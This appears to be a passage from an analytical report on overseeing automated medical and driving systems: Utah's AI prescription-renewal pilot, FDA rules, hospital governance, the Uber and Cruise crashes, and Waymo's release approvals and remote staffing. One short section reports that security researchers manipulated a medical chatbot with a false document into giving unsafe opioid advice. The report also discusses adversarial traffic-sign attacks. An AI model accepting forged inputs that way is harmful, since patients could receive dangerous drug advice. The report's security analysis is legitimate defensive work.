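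The main threats lie outside the model. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thailand use a different retinal system, from Google, and found that it rejected about a fifth of the images, partly because clinics couldn't darken their rooms. Patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Patients may also take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy, although the software doesn't look for glaucoma. Screening also doesn't help patients who are referred but never see the specialist.

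Nobody at the clinic can reasonably take responsibility for the software's reading of a retina. The manufacturer of IDx-DR says it accepts liability for errors in the diagnosis, and other buyers could ask for the same terms. The clinic remains responsible for taking the photographs properly and following up referrals.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot from Doctronic. It checks the patient's identity, finds the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history and side effects. It then approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of medication or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It is not allowed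 to start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance.

Normally, only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions. A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules so that companies can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the company over these renewals, or against a clinician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must report to the state every month.

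The office can stop the system by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but its medical authority is weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that five AI specialists oversee the pilot and that none is a doctor. The state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news.

In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. The department refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still checking every renewal. This addressed the concern about patients in April, but not about what would happen once the physician stopped checking.

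The state planned to reduce the checks in three phases:

1. A physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. The system sends the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Clinicians review a random sample.

The first phase covers 250 patients and the second another 1,000, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the plan in the state's letter.

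If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. Checking only a sample finds rare errors much more slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the company handles 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has about a one-in-ten chance each month of including a dangerous one, and by the time it is found the patient may have taken the tablets for weeks.

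#### The first five months

The state published early results in May. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28 to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of all the recommended renewals. The system would therefore have renewed about two in every 100 requests that neither physician would have renewed.

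Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about bleeding, the reviewer might see nothing wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible, but two physicians can both be wrong if they read the same incomplete history. Deliberately adding errors to some cases would give the state a better idea of which errors the reviewers catch. The state has started an independent evaluation.

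Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Inquirer that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. A patient on blood thinners may have developed a stomach ulcer, for example. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals that no physician reviews at the time, because a request for more tablets can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The patient's usual doctor may miss this too, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic does, however, send the renewal to a database that many record systems can read.

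The missing patient history is a gap at a trust boundary. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The slides later listed better requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot. Many doctors also renew prescriptions without examining the patient, so the fair comparison is between the pilot and ordinary renewals. The state has little evidence yet about whether patients do better or worse under the pilot.

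#### Security findings

In January researchers at the security firm Mindgard got a Doctronic chatbot to accept a false document and give unsafe advice about an opioid dose, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). The company and the state replied that the researchers had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the system in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also mentions an outside report that found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the chance of harm to typical users.

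A person trying to obtain drugs isn't a typical user. The useful controls against this threat work even if the user gives the chatbot false information, such as a fixed list of drugs, a block on controlled substances and a check that the prescription exists. They offer less protection if a patient lies about side effects to avoid a delay, though patients can lie to doctors too.

#### Where the pilot stands

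The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs. The original twelve months ran until late October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

Utah has approved three more clinical pilots. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its software issues first prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, once a week. After that, physicians check at least 10% once a month. Acne creams can do much less damage than blood thinners, so lighter checks make sense. Nolla also met the licensing board before it got approval, and a physician the board chose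 will oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the other two pilots, from August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, whose software plans pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need the regulators' written permission before they reduce human oversight. Every staged approval should include that condition, because otherwise a company can move to the next phase simply because the scheduled date has arrived.

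### What the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law from 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
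4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The mammography and eye systems fail the first condition. A sepsis alert is harder to classify. It advises a professional, but she may see only a score and have minutes to respond. The FDA indicated in 2022 guidance that software for such urgent decisions was generally a medical device. Hospitals had by then used Epic's model for years. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

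The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 with a more permissive version. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. More products can therefore reach hospitals without federal review, and much depends on whether a busy clinician can check the software's reasoning. The test covers only whether clinicians are able to check it, so hospitals still have to find out whether they do.

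Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients, so it doesn't seem to meet the third condition. The company's executives consider the chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and they wouldn't tell the Inquirer whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. Utah's waiver doesn't settle whether the chatbot needs federal permission, because the state's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any it needs.

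The FDA wants to see a threat model for the devices it does review. Since 2023 the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and list the devices' software components. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers model threats to the whole system, including the supply chain, the hospital's network and updates, and show how one attack could harm several patients at once. A hospital can ask the supplier for this work, but it covers security, not problems such as doctors ignoring the alerts or a clinic's room being too bright.

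A device maker normally needs a new review before making a significant change to its model, unless it has already agreed a predetermined change control plan with the FDA that covers the change. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one and what harm it could do. For example, a company might get permission to retrain an eye model on images from a new camera if the model still reaches a stated sensitivity. This partly addresses the hospital's fifth threat, that a new version is worse, because the company and the FDA agree the pass mark before the change. But the company may run its tests on other hospitals' patients, so the hospital still needs notice and its own 200 letters.

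### What is left to the hospital

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on using AI. They recommend a governance structure, local checks for risk and bias, ongoing monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. They also recommend that patients be told, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because accreditation affects whether they can bill the public insurance programmes.

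Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, thinks the recommendations are good but that many hospitals can't afford to follow them. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, he says large hospital systems estimate that vetting one complex algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small, and if they can't pay for this vetting, patients in places with few specialists may miss the tools that would help them most.

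This is a strong objection to making every hospital repeat the same work, which Cohen also criticises, but a weaker one to local testing. Hospitals could share a review of the provider's data, security and published trials, while each one checked the model on its own patients and watched how its staff used it. A rough version of the Michigan study needs old records and clinicians' time to decide who had sepsis, which would probably cost much less than half a million dollars. If a hospital can't afford that, it has no way to know whether the alert works there.

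Duke University's health system has a process that others can copy in a simpler form. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. A team registers its model with an oversight committee, which decides how much review it needs. The model then goes through four stages, and the committee must agree before it moves to the next:

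1. **Development.** The team explains the clinical problem, the intended users and the data, and shows how well the model works on past patients. For a bought model, this is where the hospital would use its questions for the provider.
2. **Silent evaluation.** The model runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see the results. The team compares its predictions with what happened.
3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** A limited group of clinicians uses the model, and the team measures whether care improves and whether the workflow holds up.
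4. **General deployment.** More staff use it, while the team monitors it and reports back to the committee.

Silent evaluation would have been especially useful for the Epic model. A few months of hidden alerts could have shown a hospital how many patients the model flagged and how many it missed, without interrupting nurses. Silent evaluation can't show how staff will respond to alerts, which is why there is a third stage. For its sepsis system, Duke had specialist nurses watch a dashboard and phone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The nurses could filter out poor alerts, and the doctor got a call from a colleague instead of another on-screen alert.

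Duke's committee, like any internal committee, needs real power to refuse. At a small hospital, the only doctor who understands the model may be the one who proposed it, in which case the hospital could bring in a reviewer from another hospital.

### Losing the skill to work without the software

Every fallback in this section depends on clinicians still being able to do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this ability at four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible bowel growths during some colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients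 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study can't show that the software caused it. Neither the periods nor the patients were assigned at random, and the patients who had an unassisted procedure afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before, which loss of skill alone wouldn't easily explain. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though a doctor could stop looking as carefully much sooner.

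The result justifies putting the threat in the register, but it is too weak to predict the size of the effect. A hospital can measure the effect by having clinicians regularly do some work without the software and comparing their results with those from before it was introduced. For example, the referral nurses could read one day's letters each month with the marks hidden. If they have become worse at it, both the hospital's outage plan and the review it relies on every day are weaker too.

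### Whom the public blames

Clinicians also have to consider what happens if they disagree with the software and are wrong. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what AI software had found in the same image and asked whether the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

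| The missed brain bleed | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No software | 56.3% |
| The software missed it too | 50.0% |
| The software found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The cancer case showed the same pattern. Agreeing with the software gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Overruling the software when it was right made her look much worse. Some participants also learned how often the software was wrong, which tended to make them more lenient.

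These were short written cases, and real jurors hear experts and argue with each other before they decide. The experiment also didn't cover the harm from following a false alarm. But a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to call patients back whenever the software flags something, even if she is fairly sure it is wrong. Her rate of agreement with the software would rise, which might lead the hospital to conclude that the software was excellent, and more healthy patients would have tests.

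A hospital can reduce that pressure before anyone sues. It can record the software's false alarm rate among the hospital's own patients, let clinicians give a short reason when they overrule a flag, and judge disputed decisions by what the clinician knew at the time. The approver should also state in writing who is responsible for each kind of error, including those caused by the hospital's choice of threshold.

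## Driving: from driver assistance to cars without a driver

A radiologist who disagrees with the software can look at the image again, but nobody has time to check a car's next move when a child runs out from behind a parked car. If the software revises its plan ten times a second, one car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and no person could approve any of them before it took effect.

Approval therefore covers one fixed version of the software, called a release, and the conditions in which cars may use it, called the operational design domain. These conditions might be the streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, by day or night but not in snow. Whoever approves the release accepts every decision it will make in those conditions.

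### Who watches and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who must take over when the software can't handle a situation.

| Level | What the software does | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or helps for a moment | The driver | The driver is always driving |
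| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment and perhaps without warning |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | The software | A person in the car, when the software asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | The software | Nobody, so the software must be able to stop the car safely |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The software | Nobody |

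The levels describe who does what, not how well the software drives. A Level 2 car may steer itself down a motorway for an hour, but its driver is still responsible throughout. The international motoring federation (FIA) warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving, and then either pay less attention or distrust the system and turn it off.

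At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so the car has to warn them before handing back control. An existing UN rule on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in that time. The software can give this much warning when a mapped motorway is about to end, but not when a mattress falls off a lorry, so a Level 3 car has to handle the mattress on its own. At the same speed, a Level 2 driver who takes two seconds to look up and react has already travelled 56 metres.

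### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber meant the car's software to do all the driving on a fixed route. Because the software was unfinished, an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene, which is the job of a Level 2 driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

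- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The software detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking just to soften a crash that the car could no longer avoid, and left the response to the operator.
- **About 1 second:** The operator looked up. She had been streaming a television show on her phone.
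- **0.02 seconds:** She began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had made safety depend more on her attention while doing little to check it. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Managers could review video of operators at work but rarely did.

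The investigators called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is related to automation bias. People stop watching closely when a system nearly always works. Uber could have tested for this before removing the second operator by checking the videos for how long operators looked away. In the terms of the hospital's risk register, Uber gave full credit to the operator's attention as a control, although nobody had measured it.

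In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but convicting only her is also close to what Elish meant by a moral crumple zone.

### One misread sign, analysed twice

Suppose a carmaker sells a car that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts its speed to match. Outside a school the limit falls from 50 to 30 km/h, but the car misses the sign and continues at 50, with almost three times the kinetic energy it would have at 30. Somebody may have tampered with the sign, or it may have been hard to read in low sun. The industry has a separate standard for each cause.

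ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. An analysis of the sign might go like this:

1. **Asset.** The car needs the correct speed limit, so the analysts protect the integrity of that figure.
2. **Damage.** The car hits a child at 50 km/h. The analysts rate the effects on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy from negligible to severe. The safety rating here is severe.
3. **Attack paths.** Somebody could alter the sign, or break into the carmaker's map server and change the limit there.
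4. **Feasibility.** The analysts rate each path from very low to high. They can consider the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need.
5. **Risk and response.** They combine damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

Rating an attack's feasibility avoids having to guess how often attackers will try it, but the rating goes out of date when somebody publishes a new technique. The two attack paths also differ in reach, since an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, while a false speed limit on the map server could affect the whole fleet.

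ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when no part is broken and nobody has attacked the car. (A third standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts.) Analysts look for triggering conditions, such as snow on the sign, a lorry parked in front of it, or a sign meant for a neighbouring slip road. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker can deal with known hazards through design changes, but it has to search for unknown ones with simulations and test drives, and can never prove it has found them all.

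*Risk Management Core* (2023), which draws on ISO 21448, points out that an automated car carries residual risk even when it behaves as specified. The carmaker must therefore say in advance how much risk it will accept.

One control that could help in both analyses is for the car to compare the sign with its map and obey the lower limit. If the sign is missing, the map still gives 30. But a false 30 sign on a motorway would now make the car slow down sharply in fast traffic. A team that analysed only low sun and snow might miss this drawback.

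#### Altered signs on real cars

Laboratory results had made attacks on traffic sign recognition look fairly easy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how widely such results applied. They tried published attacks that make signs undetectable on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The study appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

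Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations worked every time, so the low average understates the risk for drivers of the vulnerable cars.

A likely reason for the difference is that commercial systems remember signs. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign's location. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the car at every moment when it could detect the sign, while a false sign needs to succeed only once. In a simplified version of the calculation, let *p* be the chance of fooling the car at one moment and *n* the number of moments, each independent of the others:

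chance of hiding a sign = *pⁿ*

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Over 20 moments, an attack that must hide the sign every time, with a 90% chance at each moment, has only a 12% chance of success. A false sign needs to work only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance overall. Real moments aren't independent, since a sign that fools the camera at 40 metres may well fool it at 39, but the imbalance remains.

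The carmaker could reasonably lower the feasibility rating for hidden signs if its own cars pass the same tests. It shouldn't lower the rating for false signs, because Wang and colleagues didn't test those on the commercial cars. They also didn't name the models or test driverless taxis.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company decides whether a release is ready. All of them work for Waymo. They list twelve criteria:

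| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software handles other people's dangerous moves, against a benchmark such as a model of an attentive driver |
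| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | How often the cars break traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could badly injure somebody |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
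| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New problems on the road, and whether to suspend the service |

An expert in charge of each method reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which has already approved the targets the release should meet, then approves or refuses it. The Board can also set conditions, much as the hospital does, by limiting the weather the cars can drive in, their total mileage, their mileage in each city and how fast the release spreads through the fleet.

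Failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a deployment, although Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The Board weighs all twelve criteria by judgement, because nobody has a reliable way to add up such different risks. This approach is reasonable, but the paper gives no numerical targets. Since its publication, Waymo's cars have been stranded in a power cut and have illegally passed school buses. The criteria cover both problems, but an outsider can't tell whether the targets were too lenient or the predictions were wrong.

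Waymo also writes a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes this as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. Each claim needs an argument and evidence. For the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus", the evidence might include track tests, simulations and the rate of violations on real roads. A critic then looks for anything that would defeat the claim, such as a bus partly hidden by a van.

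The team that writes Waymo's safety case is separate from the staff who run the twelve methods, and another reviewer inside the company checks for bias. This is better than letting those staff assess their own work. But everyone involved works for a company that wants to expand, so a regulator must still be able to refuse approval.

### What regulators approve

In much of the world, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system.

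The regulation isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, the regulation will become binding on the ones that accept it. The United States doesn't belong to that agreement but takes part in another, for which the forum has prepared a parallel text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this text requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go into service.

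Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must become the "authorised self-driving entity" for its vehicles and take responsibility for how they drive. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when it issues a valid request. For journeys without such a person, a licensed operator is responsible for the service. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027 and to pilot passenger services before then.

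American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards, but its standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software drives. A driverless car therefore needs no federal approval if it has a steering wheel and pedals, but may need an exemption if it doesn't. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. It granted Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for commercial robotaxis in July 2026, according to the Turkish news report *NHTSA, Tesla'nın Cybercab'leri için soruşturma başlattı*. In June it had proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars.

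Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it met all federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records an inquiry, opened the same day, into whether Tesla certified the car partly by deciding that some standards didn't apply. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, sees no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the car complies.

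California also requires its own permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless testing and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses paid passenger services. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that DMV rules adopted in April 2026 let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. Partial restrictions are useful because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a whole service over problems on one kind of road.

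#### Cruise in October 2023

A regulator can make good decisions only if companies tell it what happened in a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

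Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff played the regulators a video meant to show the dragging but didn't mention it aloud, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

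The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, so the technical fault was one engineers could address. But the company had no effective rule about who must disclose what, and when. An approval could require a named safety officer to send regulators the full recording and a written account within a day, without needing permission from public relations staff.

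### The remaining human

When a Level 4 car's software can't reliably determine what to do, it can contact an employee in an office, who gives information or advice but usually doesn't steer. This remote assistance can help a car that has stopped at an unusual obstacle, as long as somebody answers. But when a child runs into the road, the software has to react before anyone could read a message.

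On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a person a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over.

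The city's account is less favourable. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault.

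#### How many staff a fleet needs

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had per car. An invented fleet shows why the number matters:

staff busy at once = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute, about eight people are busy at any time. The company needs a few more than that, because requests don't arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions about random arrivals, nine staff would leave cars waiting more than a minute on average, while twelve would cut the wait to about three seconds.

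If the traffic lights go out, each moving car sends 12 requests for help an hour. The company then needs 200 remote workers to keep up, but it has 12. Together they can answer 12 requests a minute, and each car drives for about five minutes before it needs help again, so only about 60 cars are moving at once. About 930 others are waiting, each for more than an hour. One remote worker for about every 80 cars is normally enough, but it is far too few when all the cars run into the same problem at once.

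Paying 200 people to wait for a power cut would be very expensive. Waymo chose to give its cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. The Safety Board should therefore treat the update as a change to the oversight it approved.

An automatic limit would also help, such as accepting no more passengers once the average wait reaches one minute and sending cars to park before they get stuck. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff also need to see the whole fleet to decide which cars to free first. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations. A rule requiring companies to disclose their staffing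 and test it under a simulated power cut would be a good start.

#### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also answer quickly but wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

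Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so ordinary driving in Austin is not a high standard for comparison. But the software had stopped correctly, and the human assistant made the outcome worse. Waiting a minute behind a parked bus does little harm compared with passing it, which could kill a child at the kerb. The company could require a second opinion before any car passes a possible school bus, and use deliberately planted errors to measure how often its assistants are wrong.

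### Repairs that didn't hold

The Austin incident happened after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. The company completed a software update on 17 November 2025 and formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. By 1 December the school district had recorded another violation, the twentieth of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. By late January the count was 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

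On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Schools were on holiday for part of that time, but eight months without a citation is still encouraging.

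Something similar happened on freeways, where Waymo began offering rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused the service and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. After a software update, the cars began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

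*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents that preceded the ban. As of mid-November, the ban remains until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the company must provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

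The DMV's public statements don't include a pass mark. A stronger condition would resemble the hospital's rehearsal of its daily check. Independent staff would set up closed lanes that Waymo's engineers hadn't seen, in daylight, at night and in rain, and the cars would have to stay out of all of them. The cars could then return to a few freeways with a mileage limit. Even if they passed 300 varied trials without a failure, their true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%, so the company would still need close monitoring.

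### Who produced the crash figures

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent many injuries. But Waymo calculated them itself, and such comparisons depend on which roads and which human crashes a company includes. A fleet that is very safe on average could also still be dangerous to people repairing a motorway, just as the referral model's 5% error rate hid its errors with patients who used interpreters.

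The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled last year, as the company put more of them on the road. The rate is mostly what matters to a passenger, but the total matters too because a city's emergency services have to plan for it.

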